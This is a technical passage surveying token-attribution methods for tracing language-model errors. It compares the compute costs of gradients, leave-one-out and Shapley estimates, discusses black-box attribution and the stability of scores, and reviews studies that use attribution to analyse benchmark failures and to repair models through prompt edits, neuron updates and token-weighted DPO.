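Removing tokens one at a time measures their effects directly but requires a separate run of the model for each one. Gradients and relevance propagation estimate all the effects in one backward pass. The choice depends on how many runs are practical, how much access the analyst has to the model, and how stable the scores are when nothing important has changed.

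### Counting model runs

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, with one wrong token and one foil, gradient × input and AttnLRP each need one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 50 of each. Leave-one-out needs 1,001 forward passes, one for the full prompt and one with each token removed. Estimating Shapley values from 100 random orders takes about 100,000 forward passes, because the analyst adds the tokens one at a time in each order.

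| | Forward passes | Backward passes | Extra passes for ten foils | Memory | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, AttnLRP | 1 | 1 | 9 backward | values from all layers | weights |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 450 backward | values from all layers | weights |
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | 0 | none | values from one layer at a time | two log-probabilities |
| Shapley values, 100 orders | about 100,000 | 0 | none | values from one layer at a time | two log-probabilities |

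A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass here, because the analyst needs gradients for the embeddings but not for the weights. Leave-one-out therefore takes about 500 times as much computation as computing a gradient.

The backward pass needs more memory because it uses intermediate values from every layer, which the program has to keep after the forward pass. When running only a forward pass, the program can discard each layer's values as soon as the next layer has used them. If memory is short, it can keep only the hidden states between layers and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which takes roughly as much computation as one more forward pass.

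A gradient method needs no more compute with one foil than with none, since Δℓ is still a single number. Separate maps for ten foils need ten backward passes, although these can share the forward pass. Removal needs no extra runs for additional foils, because each run produces logits for the whole vocabulary and the analyst can compute Δℓ for any foil afterwards.

### What the measurements show

Tan and colleagues timed the construction of attribution graphs, which takes one backward pass per node unless the program batches nodes. These are the times in seconds for Qwen3-0.6B on an A100 GPU.

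| Prompt length | Batch of 1 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 tokens | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 252 tokens | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 754 tokens | 2.63 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1,508 tokens | 6.23 | 3.08 | 2.67 | 3.45 |

Batching helps most with short prompts, which leave much of the processor idle. At 63 tokens, a batch of 16 is 13 times as fast as no batching. At 1,508 tokens, it is slower than a batch of 8 and uses twice the memory (1,290 MB versus 649 MB). Part of that slowdown could be chance, because the paper's two sets of timings for a batch of 8 on the same model differ. The first set gives 2.67 seconds at 1,508 tokens and 0.77 at 754, and the second gives 2.41 and 0.57.

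The times probably cover one pair of neighboring layers, not the complete graph. Without pruning, a graph of all 28 layers at 1,508 tokens would need several times more arithmetic than an A100 can do in 2.67 seconds. The memory figures must also leave out the model's weights, which take up more than 1 GB.

In the paper's measurements, time and memory grew more slowly than model size, although the paper describes them as roughly proportional to it. Qwen3-8B has about 13 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but at 1,508 tokens it took 5.5 times as long (13.3 seconds) and used 3.4 times the memory. At 63 tokens, all four models took 0.04 seconds. Prompt length affects time more than model size does, because a longer prompt needs more passes and each pass takes longer. For Qwen3-4B, doubling the prompt from 754 to 1,508 tokens raised the time from 1.9 to 10 seconds.

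Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA, which combines attention flow, second derivatives and masking, took 455 seconds to process 1,000 examples of 512 tokens on a model with 6 billion parameters. Simplifying the second-derivative part cut this to 330 seconds and lowered the score on a deletion test only from 0.61 to 0.59. At 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds. Splitting the text into overlapping windows reduced that to 690 seconds, and using both shortcuts together reduced it to 580. In a separate comparison at 2,048 tokens, simplifying the second-derivative part saved about 22% of the memory.

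The reported times for HETA are hard to reconcile with the method. HETA masks every token in turn, and a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. For 512 tokens and 6 billion parameters, the masking alone takes about 3,000 trillion operations per example. The A100 used for the timings can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second, so each example should take at least ten seconds, not 0.455. The times also grow too slowly with length. Four times as many tokens should take about 16 times as long, because HETA needs four times as many runs and each run takes four times as long. Perhaps the timed code masked only some of the tokens. An analyst should plan for HETA to take at least as long as leave-one-out.

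### Making removal cheaper

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, ICLR 2025) speeds up leave-one-out with three techniques that differ in how much accuracy they lose.

Caching reduces computation without losing accuracy, apart from rounding. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing token 600 leaves everything computed for tokens 1 to 599 unchanged. The program can store those values and recompute only what follows. When removing each token in turn from a 1,000-token prompt, this halves the work, from 999,000 token positions to 499,500. Caching saves the least for an instruction at the start of the prompt, since nearly every token comes after it and must be recomputed.

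**Coarse-to-fine removal** starts with large pieces of the prompt and then tests smaller pieces within only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose the prompt has ten paragraphs of five sentences, with 20 tokens in each sentence. The analyst removes each paragraph in turn, then each sentence in the two highest-scoring paragraphs, then each token in the two highest-scoring sentences. Including the run on the full prompt, this takes 1 + 10 + 10 + 40 = 61 runs, compared with 1,001 for removing every token individually.

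A large piece can score near zero even when its parts do not. If two paragraphs give the same wrong year, removing either one changes little, so the search skips their parts. Opposite effects can also cancel. If "Shakespearean" raises Δℓ by 0.6 and "commas" lowers it by 0.8, a paragraph containing both might score only −0.2. A search for text that supports the error would skip that paragraph and miss "Shakespearean".

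**A smaller stand-in model** can compute the removal scores in place of the large one. This can save the most computation, but the scores then describe a different model. For error diagnosis, the stand-in should at least make the same error, which the analyst can check with one run. If the small model ranks " and" above the comma, its scores can't be used to explain why the large model ranked the comma higher.

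Together, the techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast and matched the large model's exact removal scores more closely than earlier attribution methods did. That comparison was for passages of context, and the approximations are riskier for single tokens, which often interact with their neighbors.

### Models that return only text

Companies that offer models through an API usually keep the weights private, which rules out gradients, relevance propagation and any method that changes attention. Some return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, which is enough for contrastive leave-one-out because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Both candidate tokens must be among those returned, and the API must accept the beginning of the model's answer as input. *Surrogate Fidelity* used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5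 Flash Lite in this way but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which returned no log-probabilities.

For models that return only text, the MExGen method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues removes part of the prompt, has the model answer again, and scores how much the answer changed. The score can be, for example, the similarity of the two answers' embeddings or how strongly one answer implies the other.

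In one example, the model is given a passage stating that Beyoncé was "born and raised in Houston" and is asked where she was born. It answers that she was born and raised in Houston.

| Removed | New answer | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence about Houston | not in the context | 0.01 |
| Only the part about her rise to fame | born and raised in Houston | 1.0 |
| The part about her rise to fame and "and raised" | born in Houston | 0.4 |

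In the last row, the similarity measure makes "and raised" appear very important because the wording changed, even though "Born in Houston" answers the question just as well. To trace a false claim, an analyst should instead check whether the new answer still implies that claim.

MExGen limits the number of calls to the model by starting with large units of text and moving to smaller ones. Its leave-one-out version needs one call per unit, and the version that fits a linear model needs five to ten per unit, so 50 sentences take 50 to 500 calls. The linear-model version adapts LIME, which makes thousands of calls by default. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some measures that use only the output text gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities.

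Text comparison works better for a false statement than for a forbidden comma, because a comma hardly changes how similar two itineraries are. To trace a comma, the analyst could instead generate several answers to each shortened prompt and count how many contain one. These counts are noisy. With ten answers per prompt and a true rate of 50%, the results for two identical prompts will often differ by 20 percentage points. With 100 answers each, the typical difference falls to about 7 points, but testing 50 sentences then takes 5,000 calls.

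*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, once trained, explains responses without further calls to the original model. One network learns from the model's past answers to tell matching prompts and responses from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the response.

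A network that learns which sentences usually go together is a doubtful tool for tracing errors. Rezaee and colleagues describe their attribution as observational, not causal. When a model makes an error, it often has not used the sentence that matches best. If a summary gives the wrong date, for example, the network could select the sentence with the correct date because both are about the same event.

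### Can an open model explain a closed one?

The other option is to run the prompt through an open model and assume that the closed one used the same evidence. *Surrogate Fidelity* tested this assumption with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds between the two answers. This is leave-one-out attribution applied to a logit difference.

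For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's scores explained by a straight-line fit to the other's scores.

| Median r² | Log-odds of the answers | Removal scores |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Two open models | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| One open and one closed model | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Models agree less on which sentences support an answer than on the answer itself. The gap is partly an artifact, because much of the agreement on answers comes from both models separating the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² for the answers was 0.66 over all questions but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups. When both models were right, the attributions sometimes agreed more than the log-odds of the answers did.

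The low agreement on attributions is still a problem. An r² of 0.40 leaves 60% of the variation in the closed model's scores unexplained, and the worst open–closed pair reached only 0.03. Agreement was higher between closely related models, at 0.83 for Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. An open model's attributions can help choose which sentences to test on the closed model, but they are weak evidence alone. Agreement is probably lower for errors, since two models have less in common when only one of them gets the answer right.

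### How stable the scores are

Even exact methods have limited numerical precision. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that represents numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If the program rounds two logits near 20 to this format, a removal effect of 0.05 can vanish or appear as 0.125. Computing the last step in 32 bits can reduce this rounding error. Using an 8-bit copy of a model can shift the logits by more than many single tokens do, so the analyst should attribute the model's error in the same numerical format in which the model made it.

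Random sampling adds noise. In the "hot dog" example, where each word has a Shapley value of 1.5, an estimate from 100 orders is typically off by about 0.15. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. In a long prompt, most tokens have true values far smaller than the noise, so their ranking is largely random.

ABO, which searches for the attention biases that make the target most probable, starts from random biases and adjusts them for 50 to 200 steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary between runs. They average over three runs but give no error bars, so the size of the variation is unknown. It may come partly from the random starting values. With their settings, the optimizer moves each bias by at most roughly 0.01 per step, or about 0.5 in 50 steps and 2 in 200. If the starting values differ by a similar amount, they can determine the final ranking. An analyst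 can run ABO several times and keep only the tokens that rank high every time.

**Attention sinks** distort scores in a more regular way. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to gather still has to put its weight somewhere, and that tends to be the first token. In the attribution graphs of 23 failures, Tan and colleagues found that the first token contributed about 15% as much to the last position as everything else did in the early layers, and 27% to 36% as much in later ones.

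Suppose the first token scores 20, "Shakespearean" 2 and "commas" −1. Dividing all scores by the largest gives the two words 0.1 and −0.05, and both look white on the heatmap. Tan and colleagues leave special tokens like the first one out of this scaling, which gives the words 1 and −0.5. This makes the map readable but doesn't change the first token's score, and a reader who sees only the colors can't tell that it was ten times the highest word score. A heatmap should therefore be labeled with the share of the total score it leaves out.

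Contrasting the output with a foil doesn't eliminate sinks, which are tokens that score highly even when they are irrelevant. Tan and colleagues' scores are already contrastive and still have this problem. Removing tokens doesn't solve it either, because deleting the first token can disrupt the whole computation. Excluding special tokens misses sinks that form on ordinary text. In a map from AT2, which predicts removal effects from attention, Zhang and colleagues found substantial scores on common words and punctuation in a passage unrelated to the answer.

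Paraphrasing tests stability from outside the model. Pramanik and colleagues turned active sentences into passive ones, matched the words across versions and compared their attribution rankings. The rank correlation was 0.91 for HETA, 0.70 for its masking part alone and 0.54 for its second-order part alone. High stability is desirable only if the model treats both versions alike. If it used different words, a faithful method's scores should change. A method that scored words by their length would get a nearly perfect correlation even though it ignores the model. When diagnosing an error, the analyst should first check that the paraphrased prompt still produces it.

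The paper also reports that HETA's test results change by less than 1% across decoding settings such as temperature, compared with 2% to 5% for other methods. This difference matters little when tracing an error in existing text. Decoding settings affect which token the program picks from the logits, so the attribution of Δℓ for that text is the same at any temperature.

Finally, Tan and colleagues measured how much the concentration of scores varied across failures. They used the top ten tokens' share of the total score and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all tokens score the same and 1 if one token accounts for the whole total.

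| | Top-ten share, standard deviation | Gini coefficient, mean | Gini coefficient, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.066 |
| CP-LRP | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.063 |

The paper describes AttnLRP as having the lowest spread in the Gini coefficient, but the gradient method's spread is slightly lower. CP-LRP varies more than the other two. The spread compares different failures rather than repeated analyses of the same one, so it is not a direct measure of stability. Ten tokens make up almost a fifth of an average IFEval prompt and less than a thousandth of an average GAIA2 prompt, so the top-ten share would vary even with a perfect method.

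### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most and in what order, and practitioners tended to resolve these differences with ad hoc rules of thumb.

Tests on language models have found the same problem, for example between AttnLRP and leave-one-out. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, average attention was very similar across open models, with a median r² of 0.90, and was more stable than removal scores, which measure the effect of removing a sentence. But one model's attention accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in another's removal scores.

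The best method also changes with the model. On one of Pramanik and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients scored 1.87 and ContextCite 1.42 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-70B, integrated gradients fell to 0.13 and ContextCite only to 1.17. Good results on one model are therefore a poor reason to trust a method on another without checking it there.

Some disagreement is legitimate because gradients and leave-one-out measure different things, and averaging their maps would produce a number with no clear meaning. It is better to test the tokens on which the methods disagree. For the comma after "halls", the gradient method's candidate is "Shakespearean" and AttnLRP's is "commas". Replacing each in turn takes only two runs.

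### Screening cheaply and confirming by removal

The same approach works when there is no disagreement to settle. A gradient or relevance method proposes a few tokens, and removal tests them.

1. The analyst computes AttnLRP or gradient × input for Δℓ and takes the five tokens with the highest positive scores.
2. They remove each of the five tokens, then all five together, and measure Δℓ each time. They repeat this with a second kind of replacement.
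3. They remove several random sets of five ordinary tokens for comparison.
4. If the proposed tokens lower Δℓ much more than the random ones, they let the model continue from the changed prompt and check whether the error is gone.

With five random sets and two replacements, this takes one backward pass and 23 forward passes before the last step, compared with 1,001 forward passes for leave-one-out on a 1,000-token prompt.

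Confirmation can remove the screening's false positives, but it can't recover tokens that the screening missed. For example, when a fact is repeated, saturation can keep both copies off the list. The analyst can estimate how often the screening misses tokens by running full leave-one-out on a few cases and also removing repeated statements together.

### Four cases

A short prompt on an open model hardly needs screening. An average IFEval prompt has 54 tokens, so leave-one-out takes 55 runs, and a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. The analyst can therefore repeat the test with several replacements. Even removing every pair of tokens takes only 1,431 runs, which would reveal cases where the prompt contains a fact twice and either copy is enough. AttnLRP is still useful as a second check, and an attribution graph is practical if the removal scores don't explain the error.

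Leave-one-out is impractical for a 10,000-token agent log because it would take 10,000 runs on a very long text. But if the log consists of 40 messages and tool results, removing each one in turn takes only 40 runs. Replacing a tool result with a neutral message is safer than deleting it, because a tool call with no result is itself unusual. One pass of AttnLRP can then pick out tokens within the important messages, and removing them can test whether they affect the error. If the error is a wrong tool call of many tokens, a method that scores the whole span at once, such as FlashTrace, saves more time.

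An attribution graph should be the last method tried. If Tan and colleagues' times cover one pair of layers and grow with the square of the number of tokens, an unpruned graph for Qwen3-4B at 10,000 tokens would take about seven minutes per pair, or more than four hours for all 36 layers. Discarding unimportant nodes early would reduce this time.

For thousands of failures, the practical choice is one backward pass per failure. With 5,000 failures and 1,000-token prompts, that takes 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes, while leave-one-out would need about five million forward passes. The analyst can then check a random sample by removing the proposed tokens. If the removals support the attribution in 150 of 200 cases, the rate for the whole collection is probably between 69% and 81%. The sample has to be random because the cases with the clearest heatmaps are not representative. Attribution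 probably isn't the main expense at this scale, because finding the wrong tokens and valid foils takes several large models and human checks.

For **a closed model**, the only direct test is to remove parts of the prompt. If the interface returns log-probabilities for both candidates and accepts the beginning of the answer, the analyst can remove sentences and measure Δℓ, then test the most important sentences word by word. If it returns only text, the analyst must generate several answers for each shortened prompt and count how often the error recurs. If an open model makes the same error, the analyst can use it to narrow down which sentences to try, provided that they repeat the decisive removals on the closed model.

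## What attribution has found in real failures, and whether it helps correct them

Most tests of attribution use prompts that researchers wrote for the purpose. Tan and colleagues instead collected 926 wrong answers from small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. They then inspected the usable cases by hand to see whether the attribution scores showed why each error happened.

### From 926 failures to 57

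| | IFEval | GAIA2 | MATH | EvalPlus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures collected | 265 | 300 | 91 | 270 | 926 |
| Usable, according to the reported rates | 55 | 51 | 37 | 53 | 196 |
| Analyzed in the appendix | 21 | 0 | 17 | 19 | 57 |
| Explained, first round of labeling | 18 of 21 | – | 5 of 16 | 12 of 19 | 35 of 56 |

The appendix describes its 57 cases as all the usable ones from three benchmarks, but the paper's reported rates imply more than 57, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The collection may have grown during the project, since the annotators labeled 19 EvalPlus failures in one round and 34 in a later one.

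Tan and colleagues classify each failure by whether the heatmap of input scores explains it, only the attribution graph does, or neither does. The heatmap explained 34 of the 57 failures (60%), including most of those from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Many MATH failures remained unexplained even with a graph.

The graphs seem to have added little. The annotators described a cause only for failures they considered explained, which were 35 of 56 in the first round. The heatmaps alone explained almost the same number. The two counts come from different stages of the labeling, so their difference only roughly indicates what the graphs added. Even at the higher rates in the later rounds, graphs would account for about five of the 57 failures, and about a third would remain unexplained by either tool.

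These shares cover only a small part of the 626 failures on IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus. If only 57 failures were usable, heatmaps explained about 5% of the total. If all 145 implied by the reported rates were usable and the 60% held for them too, the figure is about 14%. Tan and colleagues' summary that they found meaningful patterns in the majority of cases refers only to the cases that reached the analysis.

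Errors on MATH are hard to explain with attribution because a heatmap can show that a model used the wrong number, but not that it used the right numbers and miscalculated. For example, Qwen3-0.6B miscalculated a power and wrote "0" instead of "1" after "1.4". Both digits depended on the same two numbers in the context, so contrasting the digits canceled much of the evidence for them.

### Too little weight, or too much

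The annotators assigned each explained failure one or both of two patterns. In the first, the model gives too little weight to a relevant token, such as "commas" in the itinerary prompt. In the second, the model gives too much weight to an irrelevant token, as in the program that used "(a" instead of "(min". The "(a" in the function's first line strongly supports this error in Qwen3-0.6B but contributes much less in Qwen3-8B.

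Too little weight was more common than too much on all four benchmarks. Of 20 IFEval failures, 14 involved only too little weight, one involved only too much, and five involved both. Too much weight was also common on EvalPlus and GAIA2, usually together with too little weight elsewhere.

Tan and colleagues repeated the IFEval analysis with the model's reasoning mode switched on. Sixteen of the 21 failures kept their labels. One output never ended, and in the other four the model wrote different text, which changed the target and foil. Too little weight was still the most common pattern, in 11 of 19 cases.

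The scores alone don't show whether an error came from giving some tokens too much weight or others too little. Suppose the scores of the tokens that support the comma add up to 5, and the scores of those that oppose it add up to −3, so Δℓ is 2. The error would disappear if either total fell by more than 2. Deciding which total is wrong requires a standard for how much each token should count. The annotators supplied that standard from their own understanding of the task, sometimes with a larger model's map for comparison.

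The "(a" example shows how uncertain this judgment can be. A correct program also has to use a and b, so the token is relevant to the task. The prompt contains an example with a = 8 and b = 2, which shows that the numbers can come in descending order. An annotator could therefore describe the same failure as the model giving too little weight to that example.

On IFEval, the more common label is true almost by definition. Every failure breaks an explicit instruction, and every retained failure has a Δℓ above 1, so the instruction evidently had too little influence on the output. The annotators still didn't apply the label automatically. When the model wrote "First" instead of "<<", the tokens specifying the format had strongly negative scores, and the annotators classed this as a failure that the heatmap didn't explain.

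### How far the annotators agreed

Two people labeled the cases independently, discussed their disagreements and the definitions, and then labeled again. The number of cases is in brackets.

| | IFEval, before | MATH, before | EvalPlus, before | EvalPlus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 71% (21) | 50% (16) | 47% (19) | 88% (34) |
| Pattern | 39% (18) | 40% (5) | 58% (12) | 83% (24) |

With three labels, two people choosing at random would agree a third of the time. If both used the labels at the rates in the final IFEval results (70%, 5% and 25%), they would agree 56% of the time by chance. The 39% agreement on IFEval patterns is therefore no evidence that the annotators saw the same thing in the maps before they talked.

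The later figures are much better, but they cover only EvalPlus. With 24 cases, the true rate of agreement on patterns could be anywhere from 64% to 93%. The figures show that two people can learn to apply the same definitions, but a third person might still label the maps differently, and two annotators can agree on a label that wrongly describes what the model did. The finding that too little weight is the most common pattern is therefore best read as a shared judgment about heatmaps rather than a measurement of the models.

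Tan and colleagues also looked for failure types without human labels, using the graphs of the 23 failures that heatmaps hadn't explained. A clustering algorithm grouped the failures by how relevance built up from layer to layer, producing groups of 13, 7 and 3. Grouping them by where the relevance came from gave results that matched the first grouping no better than chance (−0.004 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings). The graphs therefore provided no evidence of distinct failure types, although 23 cases are too few to rule them out.

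### Larger models and later checkpoints

A larger model may avoid an error because it follows the instruction better, or for some unrelated reason. To find out which, Tan and colleagues gave the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with the same targets and foils. In most cases Δℓ became negative, meaning the larger model preferred the foil. They added up the scores in three parts of the context: the instruction, the rest of the user's request, and the answer so far. The instruction's total was not negative in the smallest model but was clearly negative in the larger ones. All three totals were negative for corrected failures, while for uncorrected failures each total barely changed with model size. Tan and colleagues conclude that the larger models' improvements are genuine.

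Much of this result follows from how the method works. AttnLRP's scores add up roughly to Δℓ, which is negative when a model corrects an error, so their total will tend to be lower whatever the reason for the correction. If Δℓ hardly changes, the total probably won't change much either. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Small model | Larger model A | Larger model B |
|---|---|---|---|
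| Instruction | 0.1 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| Rest of the request | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Answer so far | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Δℓ | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both larger models avoid the comma, model A because the instruction now counts against the comma. Model B gives the instruction no more weight than the small model did, but its writing style favors commas less. The two can be told apart only by how the attribution is divided among the three parts. The Qwen3 results mix the two patterns, since the instruction's total turned negative, as in model A, but the totals for the other two parts also fell, as in model B.

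A second experiment followed Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose developers published versions from different stages of training. Tan and colleagues collected IFEval failures from an early version, after 1,000 steps of training on example answers, and computed scores for the same cases in 12 later versions. On average, Δℓ fell throughout. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and dropped again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Training on preferred and rejected answers lowered all three totals further, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, changed them only slightly.

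Both large drops came mainly from the request and the answer so far, while the instruction's total fell more gradually. This looks more like model B. The paper interprets the drops as the model paying more attention to the task and relying less on continuing its own text, but a change in the model's default style would produce the same pattern.

Another reason for caution is that each case was selected because one version of a model scored the wrong token above the right one by a clear margin. Some of those margins will have been unusually large by chance, so a different version would tend to have smaller margins on the same cases even if it were no better overall. This could explain part of the big drop right after step 1,000. Tracing the final version's failures back through earlier versions would show how large the effect is.

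Single cases can also be less orderly than the averages. For one mathematics failure, the average relevance per layer was 0.69 in Qwen3-0.6B, −1.29 in the 1.7B model, 0.17 in the 4B model and −0.04 in the 8B model. The paper uses this case to illustrate a shift towards negative values as model size increases, but the 4B value is positive again. The parts reported for the smallest model should by definition add up to the total, but their sum is only 0.22.

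Masking the instruction in both models would be a more direct test. If Δℓ then rises much more in the larger model, that model was relying on the instruction to avoid the error.

### Raising attention to the word the model missed

If a model made an error because it gave a word too little weight, increasing that weight should correct the error. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters had answered all 50 wrongly because it misread or overlooked part of the text, such as "remaining" in the problem about the dance class. The researchers picked the critical words in each problem by hand and increased the model's attention to them. The model then answered 45 of the 50 correctly, with no change to the text.

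This is good evidence that the model could solve most of these problems but had failed to use a word it needed, since more attention to "remaining" would hardly help a model that couldn't work out 25% of 16. It is also the most direct evidence that giving a token too little weight can cause errors, and isn't just a way to describe a heatmap.

Zhang and colleagues chose the words to emphasize themselves instead of using the scores from their attribution method, ABO, so the experiment doesn't show that attribution can find the decisive word. Someone who knows the solution and emphasizes that word also gives the model a hint. In the TokenHD experiments, telling a model only that its answer was wrong corrected some answers. Emphasizing other words in the same problems would have shown how much the choice of word mattered. The 50 problems were also selected because the model had misread them,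 so the 90% success rate doesn't apply to mathematical errors in general.

In two other experiments, Zhang and colleagues did use attribution to choose which words to replace. In 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, they substituted spaces for the words that most raised the probability of toxic output. In 5,000 neutral prompts, they replaced the highest-scoring word with "negative" or "positive" and measured how often the continuation had that tone.

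| Words chosen by | Toxicity, 0 to 1 | Negative continuations | Positive continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the prompt | 0.53 | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 0.41 | 80.2% | 68.3% |
| AT2 | 0.28 | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| ABO | 0.24 | 89.7% | 81.5% |

ABO did best in both comparisons. But neither comparison includes a baseline of randomly chosen words, and putting "negative" anywhere in a short prompt probably makes the continuation more negative. Using a simple word list to remove offensive words from a prompt might also make the output less toxic. The differences between methods suggest that the choice of word matters, though TokenSHAP and AT2 swap ranks between the two tasks.

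Tan and colleagues similarly propose using heatmaps to find the tokens that drive an error, then rewriting that part of the prompt. Their evidence is the deletion test, in which masking about two tokens stopped the model from predicting the wrong token. They did not test whether people editing prompts get correct answers sooner with a heatmap than without one.

### Changing the model's weights

Gu and colleagues change the model itself so that the same error doesn't return, whereas editing a prompt fixes only one request. They work on code models that use outdated libraries. For example, a Python release removed the "loop" parameter from wait_for, but a model trained before that release still writes it. Their method, Astra, corrects one such error at a time.

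1. Using teacher forcing on a correct solution, after each of four differently worded versions of the same prompt, the program marks every token that doesn't lead its strongest competitor by at least 5 logits. In the example, the correct token is a closing bracket and the competitor is the comma that would introduce "loop".
2. It selects neurons in the feed-forward blocks that strongly affect the choice between these tokens.
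3. It calculates a change to what those neurons add to the hidden state, so that every marked token gains the lead it lacks.
4. It applies the change, runs the model again and repeats the calculation for any token that still falls short, for up to ten rounds.

The score that each neuron gets in step 2 is contrastive:

score = Σ |k · (c · w)| / s, where the sum runs over the marked tokens.

Here k is how active the neuron is, w is what it adds to the hidden state when active, c is the direction that favors the correct token over its competitor, and s is the factor by which the model rescales the final hidden state. The calculation needs no backward pass, but it leaves out the neuron's indirect effects through later layers.

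Step 3 has to correct all the tokens together, because a correction that helps one can harm another. Suppose two tokens need their leads raised by 6 and 3, and each unit of correction for one token raises its own lead by 2 and lowers the other's by 1. Three units for the first token fix it but leave the second 6 short. Three units for the second then fix it but leave the first 3 short. Solving the two equations together gives 5 units for the first token and 4 for the second, which raises their leads by 10 − 4 = 6 and 8 − 5 = 3. In the experiments, a typical repair involved 85 to 293 tokens.

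Gu and colleagues tested Astra on 622 Python and 708 Rust tasks. The table shows the share of tasks where the model's program passed all tests. The best alternative was either STAR, an earlier method that also updates selected neurons, or brief ordinary training of a small set of added weights.

| | No repair | Best alternative | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 7.4% | 25.1% | 40.2% |
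| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 6.2% | 45.2% | 77.1% |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 17.4% | 39.7% | 61.9% |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 37.1% | 64.0% | 90.8% |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 20.3% | 45.2% | 47.3% |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 32.5% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

On average, Astra raised the pass rate from 20.1% to 66.7%, compared with 48.4% for STAR, and took 2.7 seconds per repair. It remained ahead when the test prompt used a new format. Side effects on unrelated code were small for the two larger models, but for the smallest, a measure of similarity to reference solutions fell by about 4%.

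Each repair uses the correct solution to a reworded version of the same task used to test it, so these results don't show that the model has learned a new interface well enough to use wait_for correctly in a different program. The comparison with the other methods is still fair, because they all had the same material. Gu and colleagues expect a repair to benefit every tool built on the model, but testing that would require new tasks that use the same function.

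Gu and colleagues also calculated which neurons would contribute most to a repair if every neuron in a layer could change, and compared them with an equal number of neurons with the highest attribution scores. Of the neurons in either set, only 15% to 20% were in both, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Attribution gives high scores to neurons that already push strongly for or against the correct token, but the best neurons to change are active at the right moments and quiet on unrelated text, regardless of which tokens they currently push for.

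With the same repair calculation, the score above led to pass rates about 8 percentage points higher than a contrastive gradient did and 11 points higher than a non-contrastive one, averaged over all tasks. Most of that advantage came from OpenCoder-8B. For OxCoder-9B on Rust, the contrastive gradient did better, with 85.6% against 80.5%, although the difference could be due to chance. Other parts of the method had much larger effects. Correcting the tokens one after another lowered the pass rate by 34 points, and requiring a lead of 1 logit instead of 5 lowered it by 31. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen neurons, so the total contribution of attribution is unknown.

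### Weighting tokens during training

Attribution scores could also guide training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. It treats all tokens alike, so if a rejected solution contains one wrong number among 200 good tokens, DPO trains the model against all of them. Tan and colleagues suggest using attribution to concentrate the training on the tokens responsible for the failure.

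*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents TI-DPO, a method that weights each token in a response by combining a gradient norm with a bell-shaped curve that favors the middle of the response. The method takes the gradient of the highest logit at the end of the response, so the calculation involves neither an error nor a foil. A token therefore gets a large weight if it strongly affects how the text would continue, whether or not it is the reason people rejected the response.

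In Yang and colleagues' tests with three models, TI-DPO averaged 62.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for DPO. Its token weights seemed to help, since one model scored 63.5 on instruction following with them, 58.0 with equal weights and 55.0 with random ones.

An independent comparison did not reproduce TI-DPO's advantage over DPO. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks. The model averaged 39.9 before this training, 41.0 with DPO and 40.9 with TI-DPO. The model, data and benchmarks differed from those used earlier, so the earlier gain may still be real in its original setting.

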